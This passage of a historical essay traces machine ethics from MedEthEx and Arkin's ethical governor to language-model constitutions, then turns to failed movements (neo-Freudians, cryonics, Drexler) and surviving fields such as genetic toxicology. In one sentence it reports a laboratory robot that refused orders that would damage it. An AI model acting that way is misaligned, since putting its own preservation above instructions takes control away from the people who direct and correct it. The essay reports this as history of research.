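Wallach and Allen expected a good machine to need both top-down and bottom-up methods. Their chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) presents virtues as one way of combining them. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that duties, consequences and dispositions all matter and that no higher principle settles conflicts between them. People ask some moral questions before acting and return to others afterwards to do better next time. He thought machines that sophisticated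 were a long way off. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues for the simpler, top-down method where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial.

### The Andersons' medical adviser

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson combined the two approaches in a series of systems. They started with JEREMY, a top-down program named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A user entered how pleasant an action would be for each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that was, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. An outing that is very likely to be very pleasant for one person, and somewhat likely to be somewhat unpleasant for another, scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1.

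In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen rejected act utilitarianism because it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties, which are obligations that a stronger duty can override. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, but relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues wanted a machine to work out a procedure for resolving these conflicts from cases on which ethicists agreed.

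Work on the program MedEthEx began with a dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program's three duties were avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scored how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, from 2 to −2. For autonomy, accepting a refusal scored 2 if the patient's decision was fully autonomous and 1 if it was not, while trying again always scored −1.

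The researchers gave the program four cases:

| Patient's reason for refusing | Try again: harm, good, autonomy | Accept: harm, good, autonomy | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-held religious beliefs forbid an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| False rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
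| He denies that he has cancer, and chemotherapy would give him a few more months | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| Apparent depression about a facial growth that safe surgery could remove | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

For each case the program subtracted the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. The religious patient gives (−2 − 2, −2 − 2, 2 − (−1)), or (−4, −4, 3). Reversing the signs gives (4, 4, −3), an example of a comparison that should fail. The program then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It found four rules, each of which sets minimum differences between a proposed action and its alternative:

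| Rule | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| B | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| C | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| D | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

An action is preferable if it meets any one of these rules. For example, a new patient's confused refusal will cause severe harm but not otherwise affect his quality of life. Trying again scores (2, 0, −1) and accepting the refusal scores (−2, 0, 1), so the difference in favour of trying again is (4, 0, −2), which satisfies rule C. The difference in favour of accepting, (−4, 0, 2), satisfies none of the rules, so the program advises the health worker to try again.

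Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or the loss of a large benefit. The researchers found the rule philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give only 18 possible cases. Under the rules, the health worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, the worker accepts two and challenges seven. The whole principle is short, and an ethicist could have written it without a computer. The learning method's contribution was a principle that anyone could read, test against further cases and correct. Rule B was partly a guess, since the program extended it to cases for which it had no examples.

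People made the harder moral judgement when they scored the cases. Somebody had to decide that the religious patient's refusal was fully autonomous and the resigned patient's was not, and that decision nearly settled the answer. The adviser included questions to help the user with the scoring, but the user still had to interpret the patient's state of mind.

The Andersons then built GenEth, a more general tool for learning such principles, and compared its answers with those of five ethicists. According to Winfield and colleagues, agreement ranged from 75% to 100% across areas. The most disputed area was the old question of whether to accept a patient's refusal, on which the Andersons had expected unusually wide agreement. By 2019 they had used GenEth's principles to guide an eldercare robot, in simulation and in a real machine. Their results accumulated, but within a small group working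 on a single method. *METHAD*, another system for giving medical advice, started from the same principles of biomedical ethics but used a different learning method.

### Arkin's governor and Winfield's rescue robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to restrain armed robots. He argued that a robot would not rape or pillage, and that engineers could program it to obey the laws of war. His "ethical governor" checked each attack the robot proposed before the weapon could fire. It allowed the attack only if the robot's orders required it and no rule forbade it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They were legitimate targets, but the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected such places.

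Winfield and colleagues call Arkin's proposal the earliest for a practical ethical governor and note that he had not tested it on real robots. Like the medical adviser, the governor relied on difficult judgements made outside it. It could apply a rule about civilians only if another part of the system had correctly identified them.

Arkin and two colleagues later used a governor in a robot that mediated between a patient and a health adviser. It could detect shouting, a patient standing up to leave, and the adviser asking the patient to take a medicine. If records showed that the patient had reacted badly to that medicine before, it warned the adviser.

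In 2014, Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol ran an experiment with small wheeled robots in an arena with a "hole" in it. One robot was the rescuer, and the others stood in for people who were not looking where they were going. Before moving, the rescuer used a simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict how each available action would affect itself and the others, and it preferred actions that kept a "person" out of the hole. It could do this by driving into the person's path, so that the person turned away.

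With one person in danger, the robot worked well. With two, it kept reconsidering whom to rescue as they moved, and sometimes wavered between them. It saved neither in 14 of 33 trials. The rule to prevent harm was the same in both set-ups, but the robot had no way to commit to one rescue when it could not be sure of both. Nobody would have learned this from the rule alone.

By 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including these rescuers, the health mediator and GenEth. The other two were a robot guard that had to decide whether to retaliate against a prisoner, and a robot that refused orders that would damage it. All five were limited laboratory prototypes. A care robot outside the laboratory would also have to notice that a person was at risk, judge how frail that person was and recognise whether a nurse was already helping.

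### Grants and meetings

AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. A special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006, and an edited book in 2011. These brought philosophers and computer scientists together, but the field had no regular conference series like EUROVAV.

Military agencies were important funders. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund Weld and Etzioni's work, along with the National Science Foundation and their own university, and the Army Research Office funded Arkin's governor from 2006. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research committed $7.5 million over five years to a group of American universities, including Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer, to study moral competence in robots.

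Public funders in Europe supported related work. The European Commission's ETHICBOTS project, from 2005 to 2008, dealt mainly with the ethics of human interaction with robots, and a British research council later funded work on verifying what autonomous robots would do. Private money followed in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Part of it went to projects on building ethics into AI. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cited Musk's funding as one reason to examine the field's claims more closely.

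The programme had funders, as the Biological Computer Laboratory had, but none of them required anyone to install an ethical governor or a medical adviser, and the programme had no customers.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that it is impossible to choose a moral theory to program because people do not agree on one. The Andersons dealt with this by working only where experts agree and passing other decisions to a person. That is reasonable for an adviser, but it would be harder for a robot that has to act before anybody can reply. The later disagreement over patients' refusals also suggests that experts agree on less than the Andersons had hoped. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* challenges their choice of theory as well, proposing that a machine may have only one duty, to achieve a good enough level of expected welfare.

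Moor thought critics asked too much in requiring a robot to have a procedure that gives the right answer in every situation, since people act ethically without one. He took more seriously the objection that ethics depends heavily on common sense, which computers lacked. He suggested that a robot distributing supplies after a hurricane might still do well enough if the human effort was as poor as it had been in New Orleans.

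Other critics worried about who would be responsible for a robot's actions. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller wanted responsibility to remain "tethered to humans", and Joanna Bryson argued that robots should stay tools and that their owners should answer for them. Moor replied that people could repair or reprogram a robot that behaved badly. Doing so would correct the robot but would not compensate the victim or identify who was at fault. In a fuller reply, Winfield and colleagues proposed that panels including ethicists, lawyers and users examine a machine's rules or training cases, that the machine log each ethical decision, and that people review all of these decisions during a probationary period. They also accepted that it is "by no means clear" that anyone should build machines that reason about ethics.

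Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked what purpose machines that reason about ethics would serve. Machine ethicists had claimed that such machines were inevitable because robots were entering hospitals, homes and wars. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that working in a morally charged place is different from having a moral role. Care homes, for example, use therapy dogs without expecting them to reason about ethics. Similarly, an AI system called Corti analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision.

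This example refutes the claim that machines with explicit ethical reasoning are inevitable. By 2019 even Winfield and colleagues wrote that such machines were not inevitable, while still maintaining that every system able to do harm should have safeguards in its design. But the example does not address robots that must act when no operator is available. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggested restricting where people use such robots, as people already do with chainsaws. AlphaGo's moves may be unpredictable, but they can't hurt anyone because the program only plays Go. The suggestion works as long as customers are willing to buy restricted robots.

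They also thought "moral" was a misleading name for a machine that merely avoids injuring people. Elevator doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, and nobody calls either moral. Winfield and colleagues replied with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also moral because of the intention behind it. They conceded that robots have no intentions, but said their designers do. By that reasoning, a lawnmower with a guard would be moral too, since its designer also has good intentions.

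The medical adviser is a better defence against this objection. In its first training case, it learns to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, even though the refusal will probably be fatal, because the patient has a right to decide. No measure of safety would recommend that, so the program weighs something other than harm. The objection has more force against Winfield's rescuers. A moral philosopher told him only that they could attend to "one kind of moral consideration".

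Some defenders of machine ethics had hoped that programming ethics would teach people about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out that people's moral judgements depend heavily on emotion and circumstance, so a program built on ethical theory would reveal little about them. This objection is fair if the aim is to describe how people think. But the Andersons also wanted to make ethical theory more precise, and they achieved a small result on that narrower aim.

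The article ended by calling for a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills. A year later, Winfield and colleagues knew of no such machine in real-world use, so a moratorium would probably have had little effect.

### The turn to fairness and accountability

Machine ethics soon became a small part of a much larger subject. Winfield and colleagues describe how, after 2016, the ethics of robots and AI grew from the concern of a few engineers, philosophers and lawyers into an international debate. Organisations published seven sets of ethical principles in 2017 alone. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, soon had more than 50 members, and over 20 countries and groupings followed Canada in announcing national AI strategies.

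Most of this activity was about how people should design and use AI, not how a machine should reason. In 2018 researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency held the first of their annual conferences. They studied systems already helping to decide who received a loan, a welfare payment or a longer prison sentence. Someone harmed by such a decision could complain, and a journalist or court could investigate. Machine ethicists were mostly preparing for robots that were not yet on sale. This difference in outside demand probably explains much of the difference in growth between the two fields, though no funder is on record as moving a grant from one to the other.

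Regulation sometimes reduced the need for machines to reason about morality. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A manufacturer that follows this rule doesn't need a car that can compare the value of two lives. In Moor's terms, the commission preferred an implicit ethical agent to an explicit one.

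The available record shows that machine ethics stayed small while money and attention went to neighbouring problems, but it has no break like the one after EUROVAV's 1999 meeting. A 2020 survey by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues covered 50 implementations, most of them far less complete than a working robot. Of these, 28 were based on rules of duty, on consequences or on both, the two families of theory that are easiest to program. The Andersons and Winfield were still publishing in 2019, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's four classes are still useful for regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

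### Language models and the return of the question

In 2017 another group of researchers, Paul Christiano and colleagues, found a more general way to teach machines what people want. They asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. They trained a second program to predict which clip people would prefer, then trained the first to score well on those predictions. AI companies later used the method on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce their own.

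The Andersons had also trained their adviser on comparisons between two actions, and their method produced four rules that an ethicist could read and dispute. The newer method stores what it has learned in a neural network's weights, so nobody can check it in the same way, but it works on questions that no one has scored for harm, benefit and autonomy. Moor considered the lack of common-sense knowledge the most serious obstacle, and language models have a good deal of that knowledge.

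Written principles also came back. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic described training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in 2024, and Anthropic issued a much longer constitution in January 2026. Both companies combine stated principles with learning from examples, much as Wallach and Allen had recommended. Both also let a user's instructions override some defaults but not certain limits. Weld and Etzioni had given their softbot a similar ranking, but its constraints were logical conditions that the planner checked at every step, whereas a language model has only learned to follow its principles and may fail to.

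Machine ethicists contributed to this return, but probably not much. At least one connection is traceable, since a Duke University group that received Musk-funded support in 2015 later got a share of $1 million from OpenAI for research on moral AI. But most people who write principles for language models came from machine learning or other parts of philosophy. By the definitions used here, the return is partly a revival but largely a rediscovery.

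Researchers also face the old problem of how to test a machine's moral judgement. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated a language model's moral advice slightly above that of a professional ethicist who writes a newspaper column. The same year, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that several models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that rewording a dilemma could change a model's answer when it should not have. Good advice on familiar dilemmas is therefore weak evidence of sound judgement on new ones. In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing moral competence, meaning whether a model gives an appropriate answer because of the morally relevant considerations. Ten years earlier, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz had made a related criticism of the Andersons' panel of ethicists, arguing that a test that looks only at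 a machine's decisions leaves its reasoning unexamined.

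## Intellectual movements outside AI that failed

Machine ethicists had critics, and the researchers who checked expert systems had few customers, but nobody tried to drive either group out of its field. Psychoanalysts did drive out colleagues who revised Freud. Cryobiologists, by one account, changed the rules of their societies to keep out people who wanted to freeze the dead, and an American government programme for nanotechnology sidelined Eric Drexler, who had popularised the word. Frickel and Gross count a group as an intellectual movement only if it meets resistance, and the Freudian revisionists, the cryonicists and Drexler's camp all did. But each may have failed because its claims were wrong, in which case its history is little evidence about institutions.

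### Erich Fromm and the neo-Freudians

Sigmund Freud explained neurosis largely by instincts, above all sexual ones. In the 1930s and 1940s, three analysts in the United States, who became known as neo-Freudians, gave more weight to society. Karen Horney argued that a culture's values influence what counts as neurotic, and that Freud's own patriarchal culture had distorted his theories about women. Harry Stack Sullivan focused on relationships between people. Erich Fromm, who had a doctorate in sociology, combined Freud's ideas with Marx's.

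Anthropologists including Margaret Mead and Ruth Benedict took an interest in the neo-Freudians' work, and the group eventually had its own training institutes and a journal. *Why Do Schools of Thought Fail?* (McLaughlin, 1998) dates its greatest influence from the early 1930s to the late 1950s. Fromm became famous in 1941 with *Escape from Freedom*, a book on the psychological appeal of Nazism, and his *The Art of Loving* (1956) sold more than 26 million copies. Yet by the 1980s neo-Freudianism was no longer a school comparable to that of the French analyst Jacques Lacan.

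The group broke up long before its books went out of fashion. In 1941 the New York Psychoanalytic Institute demoted Horney from instructor to lecturer. She resigned with several allies and founded her own institute. Fromm joined her, but the new institute would not let him teach analytic technique because he had no medical degree. In January 1943 its students petitioned for him to teach it. The faculty refused, Fromm threatened to resign, and Horney's association withdrew his right to train analysts. He left with Sullivan and others, who formed what became the William Alanson White Institute. Sullivan died in 1949. Fromm moved to Mexico in 1950, though he returned for several months a year to teach. Horney died in 1952.

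Most earlier historians blamed the school's failure on personal quarrels, of which there were many. Horney and Fromm had been lovers, and at her request he had psychoanalysed her daughter, who then began to stand up to her mother. McLaughlin accepts that the quarrels did damage but asks why later followers, who had no part in them, did not rebuild the school.

His own explanation begins with orthodoxy. American psychoanalysis in the 1930s was halfway between a sect and a profession. Analysts from Europe wanted to keep Freud's theory pure, while many American doctors wanted to make it a respectable medical specialty. The doctors remembered André Tridon, a bestselling author of the 1920s who had promoted psychoanalysis together with free love and socialism. Fromm offended both sides because he revised Freud, had no medical training and wrote for the public. Even Horney's rebels needed the medical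 profession's approval. California's attorney general had ruled in 1941 that practising analysis without a medical degree was illegal there, and some of her colleagues hoped to merge with a medical school.

Fromm's position gave him little reason to compromise. A typical analyst finished training at nearly 40, in debt and dependent on senior colleagues for patients. Fromm drew a salary in the 1930s from the Institute for Social Research, the group of German exiles known as the Frankfurt School, and later lived partly on his books. This left him free to say what he thought about Freud's followers. But he had no interest in founding a school, and his students gained little by calling themselves Frommians.

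*How to Become a Forgotten Intellectual* (McLaughlin, 1995) compares Erich Fromm with the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. A young literary critic could apply Derrida's ambiguous theories to almost any text and publish the result. Fromm's main theory was that economic conditions partly shape the character people in a society share, and that this character also independently influences those conditions. Testing it required an expensive team from several disciplines. Recruitment therefore seems to require problems small enough for a student to finish, as well as the regular contact that Frickel and Gross emphasise. Derrida also had more defenders. By the mid-1980s an attack on him threatened the careers of many well-connected academics, while hardly anyone had a comparable stake in Fromm.

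Fromm's reputation suffered from his success with general readers. Academics came to regard him as a populariser, and his criticisms of Freud reached people who might otherwise have become patients of orthodox analysts. Sullivan made similar criticisms, but in difficult prose in technical journals. His students edited his unpublished lectures into books, and analysts eventually accepted his approach as mainstream. Feminists rediscovered Horney in the 1970s. Fromm did worse, even among former colleagues. *Origin Myths in the Social Sciences* traces how he gradually disappeared from histories of the Frankfurt School, and Morain, in *Escape Velocities*, reports an analyst's recollection that people at the White Institute rarely mentioned him.

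McLaughlin concludes that neo-Freudianism might have survived if Fromm had died in the 1950s and Horney and Sullivan had lived into the 1960s. McLaughlin's best evidence is the later success of Sullivan's work, but Sullivan also had a medical degree, a journal, loyal students and fewer political enemies. With only three people to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most. Fromm's fame had also brought the school many of its readers.

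#### Were the neo-Freudians wrong?

Critics thought Fromm's ideas were too vague to test. The sociologist Louis Wirth complained of his "ambiguous terms", and the psychiatrist Karl Menninger wanted any revision of Freud to have an empirical and experimental basis. Sociologists later applied much the same objection to psychoanalysis as a whole. *The coming triumph of the psychosocial perspective* (McLaughlin, 2019) describes a study in which George Cavalletto and Catherine Silver counted references to Freud and psychoanalytic ideas in leading sociology journals from 1900 to 2005. The references peaked in the late 1940s and the 1950s and then fell sharply. Fromm's influence therefore declined partly because psychoanalysis itself was in decline within sociology.

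But this doesn't explain why the neo-Freudians did worse than other analysts, whose theories were no easier to test. Several of their ideas also reappeared in later schools of psychoanalysis, including object relations theory, which stresses a person's early relationships. This suggests that the profession had not rejected the school for its ideas alone, though it doesn't show that the ideas were true. By the definitions used here, other schools absorbed part of neo-Freudianism after its organisation had failed.

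Interest in Fromm has since grown again. In *Why Fromm now?*, Chancer and McLaughlin (2024) connect this with the rise of Donald Trump and right-wing populism, and with new research on emotions in sociology. McLaughlin is himself trying to promote such research, and he admitted in 2019 that it had little place in universities. So far this looks more like a recovery of Fromm's reputation than the revival of a research programme.

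### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that doctors in the distant future can revive them. Its supporters have been a small number of enthusiasts, companies such as Alcor that store the bodies, and a few philanthropists. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, puts the number of people preserved since the 1960s at only about 250. Newspapers and television covered cryonics, but mainstream scientists remained very sceptical and little research money followed. It failed in the sense that it stayed small, and it never had much of a peak to decline from.

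Muehlhauser wrote the study for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to learn how to support research on risks from advanced AI. He chose cases partly because they resembled that field. He looked at cryonics only briefly, and he stresses that he is unsure how much the causes he proposes mattered.

He suggests that supporters of cryonics made enemies early by seeking publicity before they had done much scientific work. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, resented that an idea without scientific backing got more attention than their research. Some wrongly suspected that it was also getting substantial funding. The cryonicists made things worse by speaking dismissively of cryobiology, although it was the most obvious source of scientists and grants.

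The cryobiologists then tried to keep the cryonicists out of their field. They repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies denied promotion to cryobiologists with links to cryonics or asked them to resign, and amended the bylaws to block new members with such links. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. The cryobiologists also urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

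Most of these details come from "Cold War", a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, and Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased. Some of his claims should be checkable against records such as amended bylaws and letters to a state board. The cryobiologists' motives are harder to establish from an opponent's account. They may have wanted to protect their reputation, or believed that companies were selling false hope to dying people.

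Cryonics may have failed because it was wrong, since nobody has revived a preserved person. Supporters can answer that they never expected present medicine to do it, but then they can't show that the method works. Muehlhauser allows that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth. If so, the cryobiologists' hostility resulted mostly from the weakness of the claim and had little effect of its own. The best evidence against this is the treatment of working cryobiologists. A society that denies promotion to a competent member because of an association with cryonics goes beyond judging a scientific claim and discourages others from testing it. But this evidence seems to come from Darwin too.

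### Drexler's molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler wanted to build "assemblers", tiny machines that would join atoms and molecules precisely enough to make almost any stable object. He presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). An article sympathetic to him in The New Atlantis (2004) dates his first rigorous explanation to around 1992, about six years after the book. His few but persistent supporters gathered around the Foresight Institute, which he chaired, and philanthropists provided much of the money.

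The movement was most influential at about the time it lost control of the subject. The United States announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Muehlhauser attributes this to President George W. Bush in 2003, but an open letter by Drexler, published by the Foresight Institute, cites an October 2000 magazine article about the national effort. In December 2003 Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The programme favoured chemistry and materials science, and its organisers largely excluded Drexler.

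#### The debate with Richard Smalley

In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He wrote that they would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in its place. During a chemical reaction, perhaps a dozen atoms move together in a space about a millionth of a millimetre across, and an assembler would have to hold every one of them to control the reaction fully. But its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. An atom might also stick to a finger and not come off.

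Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen spot, where ordinary chemical forces would form the bond. Ribosomes in living cells build proteins in a specified order without gripping each atom separately. In an open letter in April 2003, he challenged Smalley to correct the misrepresentation.

Their last exchange appeared that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced it as a dispute between two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute presented as a change of position. But he asked how such a device could make steel or silicon,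 since enzymes work in water. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and guide reactions by positioning the molecules. Smalley did not believe positioning was enough, because the surroundings also have to steer the atoms through the reaction.

Smalley's original objection therefore addressed a design that Drexler had not proposed, but his later question was reasonable. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build some things, but it does not show that a dry machine could build nearly everything. Drexler needed an experiment to settle that, and no one has built a general-purpose assembler.

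Each man accused the other of endangering public support for nanotechnology. Drexler had warned in 1986 that machines able to copy themselves might escape control, and Smalley feared that such stories would frighten people. Drexler's side was defending a design, but it was also attacking government policy. The Foresight Institute added in the headline of *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* that Smalley had failed to defend national policy, and KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) criticized the policy for excluding assemblers.

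#### Who took the name?

The New Atlantis argued that politicians who supported nanotechnology were thinking of Drexler's machines, while the industry's representatives meant more modest products, such as stain-resistant trousers. If this is right, his ideas helped to raise money that went to other people. This is capture, in which another group takes over a programme's name and the funding it attracts but drops the original aim. In absorption, which is almost the reverse, other researchers keep the ideas and often drop the name.

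A field can be captured when its name covers much more than the work that made it popular. Many chemists already studied structures small enough to count as nanotechnology, so they could apply for the new funding without changing their research. Once they had it, Drexler's more alarming predictions became a risk to them, and they had a reason to say he did not represent the field.

This explanation has limits. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used "nanotechnology" for precision machining in 1974, before Drexler used the word. It is also unclear whether Drexler lost money he would otherwise have had. Officials who listened to chemists might never have funded assemblers, and without the broader programme there might have been less money for everyone. The claim about what politicians believed comes from a writer on Drexler's side.

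The New Atlantis maintained that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that was true in 2004, a funder choosing between projects wants some evidence that a design will work. Doubts about feasibility are enough reason for an agency to prefer other projects, but they do not explain why those projects were called "nanotechnology", the name Drexler had made famous.

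### How the causes worked together

These cases are not equally strong evidence about institutions. Neo-Freudianism is the strongest, because the profession punished neo-Freudians for some ideas that other analysts later accepted. Cryonics is the weakest, since doubt about its central claim could explain nearly all of its failure. Molecular nanotechnology falls between them. Drexler had no working assembler, which explains why he did not get the funding, but others could have taken over the name "nanotechnology" even if assemblers were possible.

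In all three cases the main opponents belonged to the nearest established field, where a movement would normally look for recruits. The cryonicists could build their own storage vessels, but they couldn't as easily train their own cryobiologists. Sullivan was less vulnerable because he also had allies among sociologists and anthropologists, who did not depend on the approval of orthodox analysts. Fromm's supporters outside psychoanalysis were mostly readers of his books, who did not necessarily train students.

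The order of events suggests that publicity alone rarely started a fight. Horney was under pressure in New York before her popular books angered her opponents, and Fromm had lost a post in Chicago because he had no medical degree before he was famous. Smalley attacked assemblers 15 years after *Engines of Creation* appeared, but only about a year after the government announced its programme. Publicity seems to have been most dangerous when people in the established field thought it threatened their patients, students or funding. The cryobiologists' mistaken belief that cryonics was attracting large grants fits this pattern.

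Drexler's popular writing may have irritated chemists, but without it politicians would probably have been less interested in nanotechnology. This complicates the advice to avoid publicity until there are results. Drexler's more serious weakness was that he had few laboratories ready to compete for funding when it arrived.

Dependence on one founder was also a problem for Drexler, whose opponents could discredit the whole idea by discrediting him. By the late 1950s neo-Freudianism similarly depended on Fromm's reputation, and the Biological Computer Laboratory had depended on von Foerster for its grants. McLaughlin concludes that nobody should build a field around a single thinker, not even Fromm. But a movement may depend on its founder because nobody else will join, in which case the dependence is a symptom of earlier trouble. Cryonics had also hardly grown by the time Muehlhauser studied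 it, although it had several organisations and no equally dominant leader.

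## Fields that survived or came back

Some fields have succeeded despite hostility from neighbouring fields, scarce money or dependence on one person, so these conditions alone don't explain why a field fails. Genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and radiation damage genes, started when research money was tight and owed much to one well-connected administrator. Bioethics took over a subject that doctors considered theirs. In the 1960s, research on neural networks, which are systems of many simple connected units that learn from examples, lost its funding and was on the losing side of a bitter argument with the rest of AI, but it revived twenty years later.

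### Genetic toxicology

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson, working in Edinburgh, discovered that a chemical, mustard gas, could cause mutations. For the next 25 years, geneticists mostly used such chemicals as laboratory tools. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes how a few of them began to worry in the late 1960s that pesticides, food additives, drugs and cosmetics might be damaging people's genes. Damage to sperm or egg cells could be inherited, and the standard toxicity tests didn't detect it.

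Most of the field's theory and technique existed well before it took off in 1969. Frickel therefore disagrees with scientists in the field, who tend to describe its rise as the natural result of accumulating knowledge and public concern. Before 1969, the few scientists who raised the alarm met indifference and sometimes resistance from colleagues, foundations and industry. Early that year they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. Its first president, Alexander Hollaender, had recently stepped down as director of biology at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, and he knew the scientific and political elite in Washington.

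The society charged only $10 a year and did not require a degree in genetics. It had 87 members in June 1969 and 452 a year later. Conferences, workshops and similar events to promote the field rose from fewer than two a year before 1969 to about 13 a year from then until 1976.

Between 1968 and 1971, federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms, and the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois lost most of its grants. The shortage pushed geneticists at Oak Ridge towards environmental health, which Congress was willing to fund. The Biological Computer Laboratory also tried to become more useful, but it proposed an information system that nobody knew how to build, whereas the geneticists already had working methods. A general shortage of money therefore can't by itself explain why a programme ends.

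The society also recruited from the companies whose products it wanted to test. By December 1969, 44 of its 276 members worked in industrial laboratories, and drug and chemical firms later gave about $6,000 towards its second conference. Hollaender expected companies to resist regulation less if they had taken part from the beginning. The companies had their own reason to join, since they wanted to find out whether a compound was harmful before paying to develop it.

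Members testified to the Senate, and one of them, Samuel Epstein, helped draft the first version of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1970. Congress passed the act in 1976. According to Frickel, it included tests for mutation in the Environmental Protection Agency's requirements for new chemicals, which created a market for the field's knowledge.

#### How the Ames test works

A testing requirement is practical only if companies can afford the test and officials can interpret the result. The biochemist Bruce Ames published such a test in 1973. It uses *Salmonella* bacteria with a faulty gene that prevents them from making histidine, which they need to grow.

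1. A technician mixes millions of these bacteria with the chemical. The mixture usually also contains an extract of rat liver, because the liver turns some harmless substances into harmful ones.
2. The technician spreads the mixture on a plate that contains only a trace of histidine, so the bacteria soon stop growing.
3. If a new mutation happens to repair the faulty gene in one of them, that bacterium keeps dividing and forms a visible colony.
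4. After about two days, the technician counts the colonies and compares them with the number on plates without the chemical.

Some colonies always appear, because mutations also happen spontaneously. If the plates without the chemical have 20 colonies, and plates with increasing doses have 35, 70 and 150, the chemical is almost certainly causing mutations. Counts of 18, 22 and 21 at those doses would not be evidence that it does.

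Regulators could use this test because its result is a number that another laboratory can check. The test takes days, whereas a cancer study in rats or mice takes about two years and hundreds of animals. It doesn't prove that a chemical harms people, and it misses substances that cause cancer without damaging DNA, but it can help officials decide which chemicals need more expensive tests. In an interview published by the NIH, a government scientist recalls three large international studies of how well such short tests predict cancer. Expert-system researchers had no comparable measure of how often a system's advice was wrong.

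The society was four years older than the test, so the test didn't create the field. The field didn't depend on Ames's continued support either. The podcast Distillations recounts how he became a hero of the environmental movement and later called fears about chemicals overblown. By 2005 genetic toxicology was a standard part of the testing American regulators required for new drugs, according to Allen's (2005) review of Frickel's book. But its emphasis had moved from the genes of future generations, the founders' main concern, to cancer.

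Genetic toxicology also survived without a strong base in university departments. It was centred in federal laboratories and agencies, which gave stable jobs to people trained in other subjects. A lack of degree programmes, which Umpleby partly blamed for the decline of American cybernetics, seems to end a field only if no other institutions offer long-term posts.

### Bioethics

New techniques such as heart transplants raised ethical questions that American doctors had little interest in spending time on. The public also learned in 1972 that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to study these questions full-time and became known as bioethicists.

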